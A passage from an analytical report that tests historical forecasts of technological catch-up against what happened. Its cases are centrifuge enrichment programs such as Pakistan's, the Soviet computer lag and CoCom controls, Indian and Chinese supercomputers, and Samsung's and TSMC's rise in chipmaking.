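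The American and British programs of 1960 never had more than 15 technical staff each, used equipment like that in a college machine shop, and had a design ready for mass production in about 15 months. The British then hired unskilled workers, "milkmen" in Kemp's account, to assemble parts for a pilot plant. Australia was the slowest of the independent programs at almost six years, but it started with three people and never had more than six. The programs with known dates took an average of 25 months, give or take 11.

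Two features of the study make the task look easier than it may be. Kemp describes the twenty as countries that "successfully acquired centrifuges," so a country that gave up early would not appear. Syria, whose program was interrupted at an early stage, is not on the list. The study also uses "without foreign assistance" loosely, since most of these engineers had Zippe's published reports and the United States deliberately gave Britain the technology in 1960. Still, the reports are available to anyone, so a new program would have them too, along with better machine tools and computers.

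The study is strongest on what export controls can stop. For a simple centrifuge, the controls mainly cover preformed rotor tubes and the inverters that supply the motors with current at the right frequency. A country can buy unshaped metal and form the tubes itself, and British engineers drove their first centrifuges with hi-fi amplifiers instead of inverters. Governments can also block ordinary goods when they have reason to think the buyer is making weapons, but they must already know about the program to do so.

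### Pakistan

Pakistan's weapons program sped up after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, was then working for a Dutch contractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium. In 1975 he stole centrifuge designs and information about suppliers. *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (National Security Archive, 2010) reports that American policymakers discovered the theft only in the late 1970s. By then, Pakistan had bought dual-use (civilian and military) equipment from several foreign suppliers and was using it to build a secret plant at Kahuta.

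British officials took the effort seriously. *Page 43 from FCO 372113* (2023), an archive's summary of a 1978 Foreign Office assessment, cites Pakistani orders for particular inverters as evidence that Pakistan was covertly assembling an enrichment plant. Britain asked other governments to control such exports. The Americans also approached governments, but *Pages 2-3 from FCO 372113* (2023) indicates that they concentrated on reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel. Plutonium had long seemed the greater danger. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, observed in a 1983 book that specialists had paid far more attention to plutonium than to enrichment, while enrichment was coming within reach of smaller and poorer countries.

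Burr judges the British request of November 1978 "too little, too late." A month later the CIA warned that Pakistan "may succeed in acquiring the main missing components" for a significant centrifuge capability. *Pages 2-4 from FCO 96949* (2023) records that Britain detained a shipment of bellows in 1979 and looked for other ways to frustrate the program. Bellows are flexible joints that connect the segments of a long rotor and damp the vibrations that can wreck it as it speeds up. A country needs them only if it has chosen a long, fast design like the one Khan stole.

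The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* reports that by the early summer of 1981, State Department intelligence thought Pakistan was "probably capable of producing a workable device at this time," though it had a reservation about Kahuta. Kemp's chapter in Sokolski dates Pakistan's first real capacity, enough uranium for one bomb every two years, to around 1983.

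None of these official statements includes a claim that Pakistan could not enrich uranium before a given date, so this case has no lead-time ratio. The political scientist Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, finds that British and American intelligence underestimated Pakistan's progress even while watching Khan's purchases. But in their official statements, the two governments worried that Pakistan would succeed, as it did.

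### What the controls achieved

Pakistan took about eight years from Khan's theft to its first real capacity. Kemp's averages suggest roughly three years to develop a simple machine and make 5,000 of them, plus the time needed to build and start the plant. Pakistan was therefore delayed by several years. Defenders of controls can point to the American and British campaign, though the title of the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* describes only an attempt at delay. Kemp accepts that the campaign hampered Pakistan's purchasing, but he puts much of the blame on Khan. The stolen drawings were incomplete, and the machine was very hard to make. Pakistani engineers had to compromise so much that it performed worse than the simple centrifuges other countries had designed themselves. The dates alone don't show how much each of these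 causes contributed to the delay.

Burr calls the campaign half-hearted because Cold War priorities came first, so it also did not test what controls can do at full strength. In the 1980s the Reagan administration needed Pakistan's help to supply the Afghan resistance, and aid to Pakistan depended on certifying to Congress that the country was not developing nuclear weapons. Officials therefore gave Pakistan a lot of leeway.

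Jenkins reports that Kemp grants that controls force a country to make its own machines and solve its own problems, and that they limit its ability to build high-performance ones. Wood and colleagues explain in Physics Today that a centrifuge's output rises in practice with about the square of its speed, and that its top speed depends on having strong, light materials for the rotor. Iran's first production model, which descended from Khan's design, was supposed to do 2.5 units of separating work a year but managed only 0.6 to 1.0, about the same as the German machine of 1959. A country with weak machines needs more of them, but a few thousand extra centrifuges still fit in an ordinary industrial building.

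Controls also helped intelligence agencies by pushing states toward illegal suppliers those agencies could watch. Most of what the United States knew about Libya's program concerned its dealings with Khan, and investigators found South Africa's secret program through a German engineer in his network. A country that stops buying abroad removes this evidence. North Korea abruptly stopped importing centrifuge parts after 2003, Quartz reports, and in 2010 it surprised Washington by showing a visiting American scientist a large plant.

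Iraq and Libya are the usual examples of programs that failed. Iraq began its secret centrifuge effort in 1987, six years after Israel bombed its reactor. The work floundered until several disaffected German engineers arrived. With their help, Iraq built a modified Urenco machine and tested it just before the war of January 1991. Kemp told MIT News that Iraq's own institutions "possibly" limited the program. The early floundering suggests that Iraqi engineers lacked tacit knowledge, which is a technical obstacle, but the Germans supplied much of it, and Iraq had a working prototype in under four years. The war then ended the program, so nobody knows whether Iraq would have managed to build a full plant.

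Libya made less progress despite having more time. It worked for about 16 years without Western governments noticing, and bought parts and blueprints from Khan, but its program never succeeded before or after his help. Britain and the United States eventually persuaded Muammar Qaddafi to give it up, and most of the equipment went to America. Kemp thinks Libya failed because it could not organize a stable development program, a weakness that he thinks supply controls can make worse. The distinction between organizational and technical obstacles matters for deciding whether to tighten export controls, but it matters less to a forecaster, because a prediction that Libya could not build a working enrichment plant would have been right in either case.

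## Computers: the Soviet lag, and supercomputers denied to India and China

The CIA predicted in 1973 and again in 1985 that the Soviet Union would stay behind in computers, and the country was still behind when it dissolved in 1991. Parity in computers is harder to reach than a first atomic bomb test because the leader keeps bringing out better machines. Once the Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949, it had reached that milestone for good, whatever the Americans built next.

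### Two forecasts that held

The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) assessed Ryad, a Soviet program to build a family of computers modeled on IBM's System/360. The report inferred that Moscow wanted to make 3,000 to 5,000 Ryads a year by 1975, and predicted that it would probably make a few hundred. It estimated that even 3,000 of the simplest models would need 50 to 60 million integrated circuits, when the whole country had made only 30 to 40 million in 1972, and 10,000 magnetic disk units, of which Soviet factories made almost none. Assembling the processors would take four plants the size of the one in Minsk, the country's largest, and the CIA knew of no new ones under construction. In the longer run, the report predicted, Ryad would probably "keep the Soviet computer industry technologically inferior" to its Western and Japanese competitors.

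That last prediction named no date, so it has no lead-time ratio. But the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) gives the position twelve years later, based on when each side first delivered equivalent civilian products:

| Technology | Estimated American lead in 1985 |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4 to 6 years |
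| Large multiuser and real-time software | 5 to 10 years |
| Mainframes (Ryad against IBM) | 7 to 8 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 years |
| Magnetic tape drives | 18 years |

Delivery dates understate the Soviet lag because they leave out volume and quality. Companies outside the communist countries shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the analysts suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. To account for quantity, quality and cost, they added about four years to the mainframe lag. Low output was also a cause of the lag. American chipmakers said that so many of their chips worked largely because huge production runs quickly exposed faulty manufacturing steps.

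The analysts expected the American lead in every major computer technology to grow by one to three years by 1986, and the Soviets to fall further behind throughout the decade. But they gave the Soviets about an even chance of a breakthrough in a field such as optical computing or optical storage.

*High-Performance Computing*, by Goodman, Levin and colleagues, describes the state of Soviet computing soon after the Soviet Union dissolved. The Soviet chip industry had never managed reliable large-scale production with features smaller than 1.5 microns, which limited a chip to about 30,000 transistors. It had made no single-chip microprocessor as dense as Intel's 386, which dates from 1985. By the end of 1991 the lag in microprocessors was therefore at least six years and still growing, compared with the CIA's estimate of four to six years. Storage devices were also still poor. Vladimir Levin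 had designed Soviet computers, so this is not only an American view.

The CIA also expected no Soviet supercomputer before 1985 and thought the first would be the Elbrus-2. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) dates the ten-processor Elbrus-2 to the mid-1980s and puts its speed at 94 megaflops (million arithmetic operations a second). The American Cray-1 had a theoretical peak of 160 megaflops in 1976. The CIA was right about the date, but the Elbrus-2 was perhaps too slow to be called a supercomputer.

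Soviet computing was years behind, but the CIA believed that the military had enough computers for high-priority projects that needed only a few machines. Soviet long-range missiles carried three computers in case one failed, while the American Minuteman carried one. CIA analysts knew of no test mission that had failed because of the computers. The lag did more harm to ordinary factories, and to tasks such as missile defense that needed very fast computation.

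These forecasts were probably more accurate than those about the bomb because the analysts could see the products. They had Soviet catalogs, export brochures and trade-fair exhibits, and an American firm had obtained a Soviet microprocessor in 1978. They could date dozens of products and extend the trend, whereas the forecasters of the 1940s had to guess at a single secret project.

### Why the Soviet Union copied IBM

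Soviet leaders had reached the same conclusion as the CIA. *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) uses declassified archives to show that in 1967 they accepted that their earlier measures had failed and the gap was still growing. That year Levin took charge of the pilot project for a new family of computers, with six months to finish it. In the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*, he describes how the country chose its model.

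System/360 was a range of large and small machines that could all run the same programs. Soviet computers generally could not run each other's programs. Copying System/360 would give Soviet users access to IBM's software, but in January 1967 a commission under the academician A. A. Dorodnitsyn decided that the copy had to be exact for the software to work. Some officials kept arguing for British or German machines until the end of 1969. Licenses for those were cheaper, but the government did not provide the foreign currency in time. IBM's documentation was also much more complete, and Soviet bookshops already sold translations of some of its manuals.

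Copying explains why the gap stayed the same size. A copier can start only after the original appears, and must adapt the design to its own components and organize production. The first Ryads reportedly reached customers in early 1972, when IBM had already moved on to its System/370. Soviet designers based their next family on the 370, and it entered production in the late 1970s. Both families arrived seven to eight years after the originals. In 1973 the CIA had expected Soviet industry to "freeze the RYAD design," but the designs advanced at about the same pace as IBM's.

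Copying was also expensive. Dorodnitsyn estimated the cost of developing Ryad at 10 billion rubles, or $13.8 billion at the official exchange rate, while System/360 had cost IBM about $5 billion. IBM's software was also harder to adapt than the Soviets had expected.

Bodrova and Kalinov attribute the decision to copy IBM partly to ministries that put their own interests first, and find that the government ignored other options from leading scientists. Levin defends the decision, arguing that nobody in the country would have seriously tried to write comparable system software. The gap was already growing before anyone copied IBM, so copying cannot have created it. An original design would also have depended on the same Soviet chips, disks and factories. The Elbrus machines were original designs that depended on them, and they were at least as far behind their American competitors as Ryad was.

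### What the export controls contributed

From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on sales to the Eastern Bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. In 1985 the CIA listed nine causes of the Soviet lag, all of them domestic, and CoCom was not among them. Central planning could not adjust to frequent design changes, for example, and secrecy kept institutes from learning about each other's work. Managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk trying anything new. Officials also feared that too many computers would loosen their control over information.

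Even when the Soviets got everything they asked for, production could fall far short. A Japanese company built them a complete factory in Yerevan to make plated-wire memory, an early type that keeps its data when the power is off, and handed it over in December 1976. The plant could make 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, less than 5 percent of its capacity for that period, because Soviet metals were so poor. The Japanese company itself stopped making this kind of memory in 1976.

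There is also evidence that the controls mattered. The CIA wrote in 1973 that CoCom had hindered Soviet efforts to get the technology for integrated circuits. Much Western equipment reached Soviet chip factories anyway, but the Soviets had not managed to buy a complete plant. Washington had also just blocked an American firm from selling them two plants, worth nearly $50 million, for making magnetic tape and disk packs. In 1985, disks and tape were among the worst Soviet weaknesses, and the CIA thought that getting complete factories or detailed know-how could narrow a particular gap, at least for a time.

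CoCom's controls were tightest on the most powerful computers. Goodman and colleagues call the controls on these machines "effective beyond reasonable expectations", with few known cases in which a restricted country secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer. However, Goodman, Levin and colleagues note that Soviet rules also barred the country's supercomputer designers from using Western components, so CoCom was not the only barrier. The controls probably kept the Soviets from making up for particular weaknesses by buying Western technology, but the Yerevan plant suggests that domestic problems would have left them well behind even without CoCom.

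### India's Cray and the PARAM

India, though outside the Eastern Bloc, had tested a nuclear device and had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1987 the United States agreed to sell it a Cray X-MP supercomputer for weather forecasting, but a smaller model than India had wanted. Goodman and colleagues write that the security conditions made the machine inaccessible to India's scientific community, though they date its installation slightly too early, to 1986.

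These conditions and the price of foreign machines led India to build its own. The Center for Development of Advanced Computing, in Pune, completed the PARAM 8000 in 1991. A Cray of that period had a few very fast processors, whereas the PARAM divided a problem among many slower ones. It used transputers, processors made by the British firm INMOS with built-in links for connecting them to each other. According to Goodman, Levin and colleagues, it was straightforward to connect several hundred transputers to reach a theoretical peak of several hundred megaflops.

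The PARAM 8600 followed in 1992. It added Intel's i860 processor and, with 64 processors, had a peak speed of 1.5 gigaflops (1,500 megaflops). Peak figures overstate the practical speed of this kind of machine, because processors often sit idle waiting for data from one another. Programmers had to rewrite their software for the machine, and the center in Pune employed over a hundred people on such work. Still, customers in India and five other countries, including Germany and Britain, installed more than 30 PARAMs.

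India designed and assembled these computers but did not make their main chips, which were INMOS transputers. INMOS had produced over a million of them, and their principal distributor had an office in India. The United States had restricted a finished computer while the parts for a different kind of computer were on open sale. India got around the restriction by building that other kind, much as centrifuge builders had avoided the need for a diffusion plant, except that India still relied on foreign suppliers.

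The American conditions limited how India could use the Cray. They included no prediction about what India could build, so the case is an example of a response to denial and is not scored for accuracy.

### Which computers could still be controlled

By the early 1990s, computers built with ordinary chips were also reaching the speed at which the United States classed a machine as a supercomputer. Exporting any machine above that speed required special permission and safeguards. A 1984 agreement with Japan set the limit at 100 megaflops. The two governments changed it in 1991 to 195 Mtops (million theoretical operations per second, a unit roughly equal to the megaflop), and the United States raised it to 1,500 Mtops in February 1994. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee challenged him to lift the limits because the company's desktop products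 now exceeded them.

American law gave exporters another way to challenge a control, called foreign availability. They could argue for removing the control if a restricted country could already get a comparable product elsewhere. In effect, officials had to check whether the rival depended on American suppliers. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) found the procedure "seriously flawed." It required evidence that a restricted country was already using the product, so a decision could come only after the control had failed. Nobody had properly defined terms such as "sufficient quantity," and each agency interpreted them to suit itself.

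The subpanel wanted officials to look at the product itself. It proposed eight signs that a computer had become a commodity, and said that any machine with six of them was impossible to control. The signs included production of at least a million units, a price below $25,000 and a volume of less than a cubic meter.

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart developed this approach in their 1995 study, which the US Commerce Department helped to fund. They wanted to set the export limit between a floor and a ceiling. The floor was the speed of the best computer that governments could not realistically keep from a determined buyer, so a lower limit would fail. The ceiling was the lowest speed above the floor that an important military task required, so a higher limit would release computers capable of that task.

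In mid-1995 they put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. Machines at that level were multiprocessors such as the Silicon Graphics Challenge, which held up to 36 processors. A customer could legally buy a small version for a few hundred thousand dollars or less and add processor boards later without the maker knowing. Dealers sold many of them, and thousands were already in use. The authors assumed that a new model of this kind would escape control about two years after it first shipped, once a used market had developed.

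The largest supercomputers could still be controlled because their makers sold them directly and in small numbers, and sent their own engineers to install and service them. Goodman, Levin and colleagues counted just over 300 of Cray's main machines worldwide. They also thought it worth controlling the source code of the software that ran large parallel machines and the technology for manufacturing custom chips.

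The first cluster of military research tasks above the floor began at about 7,000 Mtops, so a threshold could still be useful. But the 1995 study projected that the floor would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. A threshold set in 1995 could therefore protect those tasks for about two years. The study recommended a review at least every twelve months, and said that most military uses of computing were probably already possible on machines that nobody could control, or soon would be.

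In October 1995 Clinton announced new export limits, based in large part on *Building on the Basics*. Civilian buyers in countries such as Russia, China and India could now get computers of up to 7,000 Mtops without a license. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, wrote in 1998 that the study had found control impractical below 7,000 Mtops. That figure was closer to the study's forecast for 1997 than to its finding for 1995.

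### China's Sunway TaihuLight

The 1995 study came close to claiming infeasibility. Goodman and colleagues considered how engineers in restricted countries, such as Russia, China and India, might match Western multiprocessors. They judged that using faster processors was "essentially impossible," using more of them was "increasingly unlikely," and writing better software would be difficult. They were describing the market of the mid-1990s and named no date, so the statement has no ratio. Anyone who took it to mean "never" was wrong by June 2016, when a Chinese computer with Chinese-designed processors led the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest machines.

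Before that, China already held first place with Tianhe-2, which ran on American chips from Intel and had led the ranking since 2013 at 33.9 petaflops (33.9 million billion operations a second). In February 2015 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to the university that had built it and to three Chinese supercomputer centers, and Intel could not get a license to supply Xeon chips for an upgrade. The department said it imposed the restrictions because the centers' machines were believed to support work on nuclear weapons. It did not predict that China could not replace the chips, so this case is not scored either.

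The new leader, Sunway TaihuLight, was in Wuxi. It reached 93 petaflops on the test that decides the ranking, nearly three times Tianhe-2's speed, and had a theoretical peak of 125 petaflops. It had 40,960 SW26010 processors, each with 260 cores, of which 4 managed the work and 256 did most of the calculation. The design saved power and space by giving the cores very little memory of their own, which made the machine hard to program. On a second test, which depends more on moving data than on arithmetic, TaihuLight was slower than Tianhe-2 and reached only about 0.3 percent of its theoretical peak.

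The Xeon ban did not start the program that produced TaihuLight, although people often describe the machine as China's answer to it. TaihuLight appeared only 16 months after the ban, too soon to have designed a processor and built a supercomputer around it, and an earlier Sunway computer had used Chinese-designed processors in 2011. The ban may have given the program more money or urgency. The upgrade of Tianhe-2 is a better measure of China's response. Its builders kept the older Xeons but replaced the Intel accelerator chips with their own design, and the machine reached 61 petaflops in 2018, three years after the ban.

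TaihuLight showed that China could design a processor for the world's fastest computer. Its developers did not disclose which foundry made the SW26010 or on what process node, so it is unclear whether China could also manufacture such a processor without foreign help.

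## Memory and logic chips: Samsung and TSMC

In 1983 Japanese analysts reportedly gave five reasons why Samsung, a South Korean company that made televisions and refrigerators, could not succeed in memory chips. Samsung led the world in memory chips within ten years. In 2012 a senior Intel engineer said that the foundry model, in which one company designs a chip and another manufactures it, was collapsing. TSMC, the largest foundry, overtook Intel six years later.

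### The five reasons

Samsung wanted to make DRAM, the memory that holds a computer's working data. DRAM generations are named for the number of bits on one chip, so a 64K chip holds about 64 thousand bits and a 64M chip about 64 million. Each generation held four times as much as the last.

Korean newspapers and business books often repeat that the Mitsubishi Research Institute, a Tokyo think tank, published a report on why Samsung would fail. They usually give these reasons:

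- South Korea's home market was too small.
- Its supporting industries were weak.
- Its infrastructure was inadequate.
- Samsung was too small a company.
- Samsung's technology was poor.

These accounts rarely quote the Japanese text or name its author, so its exact wording is uncertain. The institute may also have had an interest in the matter, because it belonged to the same group as Mitsubishi Electric, which made DRAM. Mitsubishi was the world's seventh-largest chip company in 1989, according to *Japan's Strategic Comeback in the Global Chip Race* (2025) by AMRO, a research office that monitors East Asian economies.

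Similar doubts are easier to trace. Asia Economy's *"I Will Build a Global Top-Tier Company," Lee Kun-hee's Pledge* reports that foreign companies doubted Samsung, which had only just begun to make color televisions. The same newspaper's *What Are the "Tokyo Declaration" and the "New Management Declaration"?* describes a belief that only countries with over 100 million people and a national product above $10,000 per person could make chips. South Korea had about 40 million people and $2,000 per person. In 1983 only the United States and Japan met both conditions, and they already dominated memory chips. The rule described the incumbents but didn't explain why a smaller or poorer country would fail.

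Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul, toured an IBM chip plant in 1982 and asked why IBM was willing to show it to him. He was told, "Just by looking, you can't copy it," according to The Korea Times' *Who helped Samsung become chip giant* (2026). The claim was probably true as worded, but Samsung had other ways to learn.

The CIA was less skeptical. In a June 1983 report, it judged that South Korean firms had shown "a strong capability to assimilate new technology" but had weaknesses in marketing.

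### From 64K to 64M

| DRAM generation | Samsung's first working chip | Distance behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 64K | 1983 | About 4 years |
| 256K | 1984 | About 3 years |
| 1M | 1986 | About 2 years |
| 4M | 1988 | About 6 months |
| 16M | 1990 | Roughly level |
| 64M | 1992 | None (Samsung was first) |

The four-year gap comes from The Korea Times and the three-year gap from *FAB / VOL. II*, an unsigned online history. Asia Economy's *From Kim Kwang-ho to Kim Ki-nam* calls the 64M chip the world's first. Accounts of the generations in between differ by up to about a year. All these dates are for working samples, and volume production came later.

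Samsung already had some useful semiconductor experience in 1983. Lee's son, Lee Kun-hee, had bought half of a bankrupt Korean chipmaker with his own money in 1974. By the end of the decade, the chipmaker was making 100 million transistors a month, which sold for one or two cents each. DRAM was far more difficult to make.

For the 64K chip, Samsung licensed a design from Micron, a small American memory maker. It also got memory technology from the Japanese company Sharp. It hired Korean engineers who had trained and worked in the United States, and opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley to employ more of them. Development began in May 1983 and took about six months. Lee Sang-ryeol says in *Complacency is the biggest enemy* that Samsung then built its Giheung factory in six months, rather than the usual minimum of 18, partly by using heaters to dry the concrete. By the end of 1984, Samsung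 had invested 247.5 billion won, or about $300 million, in its two chip plants, according to figures in Joo Dae-young (주대영, 2019).

Then the price of a 64K chip fell from around $4 in 1984 to about 30 cents by mid-1985, and Samsung was losing a dollar or more on each one. By 1987 its chip business had lost over 100 billion won, more than $100 million. The rest of the Samsung group covered the losses and kept building factories. Intel, which had sold the first successful DRAM, left the DRAM business.

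Samsung also benefited from a trade dispute. In 1986 Japan agreed to stop its chipmakers from selling below cost in the United States, which raised prices for everyone. American companies had come to think they could not beat Japan in memory, and according to The Korea Times, they were looking for a challenger who could. Intel began buying another kind of memory chip from Samsung and selling it under its own name. A worldwide DRAM shortage in 1988 then made Samsung's chip business profitable.

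By this time technology was harder to license. Joo explains that Samsung and its Korean competitors Goldstar and Hyundai started a joint 4M project in October 1986 because the United States and Japan were guarding their knowledge closely. The 4M generation also needed a new design. DRAM stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor, and there was no longer enough room to lay the capacitor flat. Engineers could stack it on top of the silicon or dig a trench for it, but a trench was harder to make, and a defect at the bottom was hard to find. Samsung chose stacking in 1987. Moon, in *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years*, credits this decision with putting Samsung ahead of its competitors.

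In 1992 Samsung became the largest DRAM maker. VLSI Research (2012), a firm of chip-industry analysts, says that Korean companies had passed Japan by 1993, mainly because of lower costs. They got more working chips from each wafer by tracking down the causes of defects rather than making the whole factory ever cleaner. They also used 8-inch wafers, which have 78 percent more area than 6-inch ones and so yield many more chips for a modest increase in processing cost. Meanwhile, Japanese companies had to repay bonds that had financed their 1980s expansion, and the strong yen made their exports more expensive.

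### What the five reasons got wrong

Most of the reasons described South Korea in 1983 fairly, but Samsung could make up for each weakness. It sold most of its memory abroad, where one company's DRAM could usually replace another's, so the small home market mattered little. It imported the machines and materials that Korean industry could not supply. The government gave special zoning approval for the Giheung plant. Samsung's electronics business was small by Japanese standards, but it had the backing of a large group and licensed or hired the expertise it lacked. S. Ran Kim, of the Sussex European Institute, notes that Korean firms reached the frontier only in a narrow range of products. Concentrating on one standard product made it easier to succeed in a country with few supporting industries.

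The reported claim has no date, so its lead-time ratio cannot be calculated. "Succeed" is vague, but Samsung's market leadership in 1992 disproved the claim under any reasonable meaning of the word. Its working 64K chip in 1983 did not, because the company went on to lose money for years. Shin (2015), in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, observes that leadership in memory passed from the United States to Japan and then to Korea, where it stayed for the next two decades.

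### Bohr's prediction

Logic chips, such as processors, process data rather than store it. Until TSMC opened in 1987, nearly every company that sold them made its own. Stratechery's *Intel and the Danger of Integration* explains that the few companies without factories had to rent spare capacity from larger ones, which might steal their designs or stop making their chips. TSMC made chips only for other companies. This allowed many "fabless" companies, which design chips but own no factory, to grow.

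On April 23, 2012, Intel presented its first processors with FinFET transistors. A transistor is a switch, and its gate turns the current on and off. In the older flat design, the gate lies on top of the current's path. If the path is very short, some current leaks underneath even when the switch is off, which wastes power and heats the chip. In a FinFET, the path stands up from the silicon like a fin and the gate covers it on three sides, so the gate can shut off the current more completely.

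At the event, Mark Bohr, who had worked at Intel for over thirty years and led much of its manufacturing research, told the trade paper EE Times, "The foundry model is collapsing" (Merritt 2012, *Intel exec says fabless model "collapsing"*). His evidence was that TSMC would offer only one version of its next process, at 20 nm, and apparently could not make FinFETs at that node. He added that Qualcomm, a fabless designer of phone chips, "won't be able to use that process."

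Bohr argued more broadly that owning both design and manufacturing "really helps us solve the problems dealing with devices this small." There were good technical reasons to think so. A designer can make a flat transistor any width, but can widen a FinFET only by adding whole fins. At 20 nm, manufacturers also had to print the finest layers in two exposures, which limited where designers could put the wires. Design choices therefore depended more than before on manufacturing details that were still changing. EE Times agreed that designers and manufacturers had to work ever more closely, and noted that an Nvidia engineer had recently made the same point.

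The foundries were also having trouble. Qualcomm could not get enough 28 nm chips from TSMC. Jones (2012) replied to Bohr in *The fabless-foundry model will survive (at least through 14-nm)*, but conceded that too few 28 nm chips met their speed and power targets. 3D InCites, a trade site, said Bohr might be right about the advantages of integration below 22 nm, but saw no reason to expect the whole fabless model to collapse.

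The reporter wrote, paraphrasing Bohr, that foundries and fabless companies "won't be able to follow where Intel is going." People often quote this sentence as Bohr's own words. SemiWiki, a chip-industry site, put it in quotation marks a few days later, in a reply that called it "complete nonsense."

Some of Bohr's actual statements held up better than others. TSMC's 20 nm process did use flat transistors, as he said, and TSMC's chairman, Morris Chang, confirmed two days after the article that FinFETs would come after 20 nm. SemiWiki wrongly expected TSMC to offer both flat transistors and FinFETs at 20 nm. But Qualcomm did use the 20 nm process, including for its main phone processor of 2015, though reviewers complained that the chip ran hot. The foundry model did not collapse. Bohr gave no date, so his claim has no lead-time ratio, but "is collapsing" implied that the collapse had already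 begun.

### How TSMC overtook Intel

| Milestone | Intel | TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| First FinFET products | 2012 (22 nm) | 2015 (16 nm) |
| Volume production at "10 nm" | 2019 | 2017 |
| Volume production at "7 nm" | 2023 (renamed Intel 4) | 2018 |
| First volume production with EUV | 2023 | 2019 |

The process names exaggerate Intel's delay. Intel's 10 nm process of 2019 fitted about as many transistors into a square millimeter as TSMC's 7 nm process of 2018, so the fairest comparison is between those two. By that comparison, TSMC went from about three years behind Intel to one year ahead.

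Intel's own difficulties explain much of the change. It had planned to introduce its 10 nm process in about 2015 and fit 2.7 times as many transistors in a given area as at 14 nm, rather than the more usual doubling. It also adopted new materials for some of the wiring and printed the finest layers with DUV light in four or more exposures. Each extra exposure added cost and another chance of error, and for years too few of the chips worked. Bohr had mentioned part of this plan at the 2012 event, saying that Intel would love to have EUV for 10 nm, "but we are not counting on it."

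TSMC's original 7 nm process of 2018 also used only DUV, so early adoption of EUV does not explain how it took the lead. TSMC attempted less at each step, and its 10 nm process gave it a year of practice before 7 nm. EUV better explains why the lead grew. TSMC used it for a few layers of an improved 7 nm process in 2019 and for more layers at 5 nm in 2020, three years before Intel shipped any product made with EUV.

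TSMC also benefited from its customers' large orders. McKinsey's *The potential shake-up in semiconductor manufacturing business models* estimates that phones and other mobile devices took about 60 percent of the most advanced foundry output in 2012. Apple, which sold more than a hundred million phones a year, moved its main processor to TSMC in 2014. These orders gave TSMC the production volume that the Soviet chip industry had lacked and helped pay for its next factories. Intel had turned down the chance to make the first iPhone's processor and still depended mainly on personal computers and servers.

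Bohr was right that designers and manufacturers had to work together, but they did not have to belong to the same company. TSMC gave its customers detailed design rules for the shapes and spacings it could print reliably. It developed these rules with companies that sold design software and ready-made circuit blocks, so customers could start designing chips before the process was finished. Owning both design and manufacturing became a disadvantage for Intel, which had fitted its new processor designs so closely to its 10 nm process that delays to the process also delayed the processors. It later redesigned one of them for the older 14 nm process.

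In 2012 Bohr said Intel did not want to be in the foundry business. In 2021 Intel set up a foundry division to make chips for other companies, and by 2024 TSMC was making the main part of some of Intel's own processors. Japanese chipmakers had also kept both designing and making their own chips, and AMRO lists their failure to adapt to the split between designers and foundries among the reasons for Japan's decline in chipmaking.

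### Challengers that did fail

If Bohr did say that foundries could not follow Intel, he was right about two of them, GlobalFoundries and UMC. GlobalFoundries, which made processors for Intel's competitor AMD, gave up its own 14 nm process and licensed one from Samsung. In August 2018 it abandoned 7 nm, although development was far along, and AMD moved its most advanced work to TSMC. UMC, another Taiwanese foundry, also stopped at 14 nm.

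The reason he gave was less accurate. GlobalFoundries stopped because a 7 nm factory cost billions of dollars and it expected too few orders to pay for one. Its customers designed their chips elsewhere, but that does not explain the decision, since TSMC's customers did too. The advantage of volume that helped TSMC pass Intel also made it hard for a third or fourth foundry to survive.

Samsung failed in cars with much the same approach that had worked in memory chips. It licensed technology from Nissan, hired experienced people and spent heavily on a factory. Hyundai, Kia and Daewoo had opposed its entry, arguing that South Korea already had too many car plants. Kotaro Tani (谷光太郎), in *韓国財閥主導の半導体産業，自動車産業の特色（2）*, describes an industry plan of around 1995 to raise annual capacity from 2.8 million cars to 4 million by 2000. Samsung sold its first car in 1998, during the Asian financial crisis,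 and its car company went into receivership the next year. The incumbents had correctly predicted a glut, but they had not predicted that Samsung would be unable to build a car.

### Entering a market without export controls

No government was trying to keep Samsung or TSMC out of advanced chips. TSMC could buy the same lithography machines as Intel. Samsung's competitors guarded their designs, and Texas Instruments sued it over DRAM patents in 1986, but Samsung could settle that suit with money. The joint 4M DRAM project shows that Korean firms could keep developing chips when foreign companies would not share designs. They still bought foreign machines, though, so the project doesn't show what would have happened without them.

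During the 1980s, equipment makers also increasingly built the knowledge of how to make DRAM into their machines, and their engineers helped customers install and maintain them. A newcomer could therefore buy some of the tacit knowledge that had taken incumbents years to acquire. A rival under export controls has to replace both the machines and the experience of the engineers who support them.

Of the five reasons, the weakness of supporting industries would matter most to such a rival. It did little harm to Samsung because Japanese and American companies supplied what Korean industry could not. Without them, Samsung would have needed a Korean lithography industry before it could make its first competitive DRAM, and it is unlikely to have developed its 64K chip in six months. A small home market would not be a problem for a country as large as China. Chinese customers cut off from foreign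 chips may buy worse domestic ones, which would pay for the practice that Samsung had to finance through its losses.

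## China's stealth fighter and its jet engines

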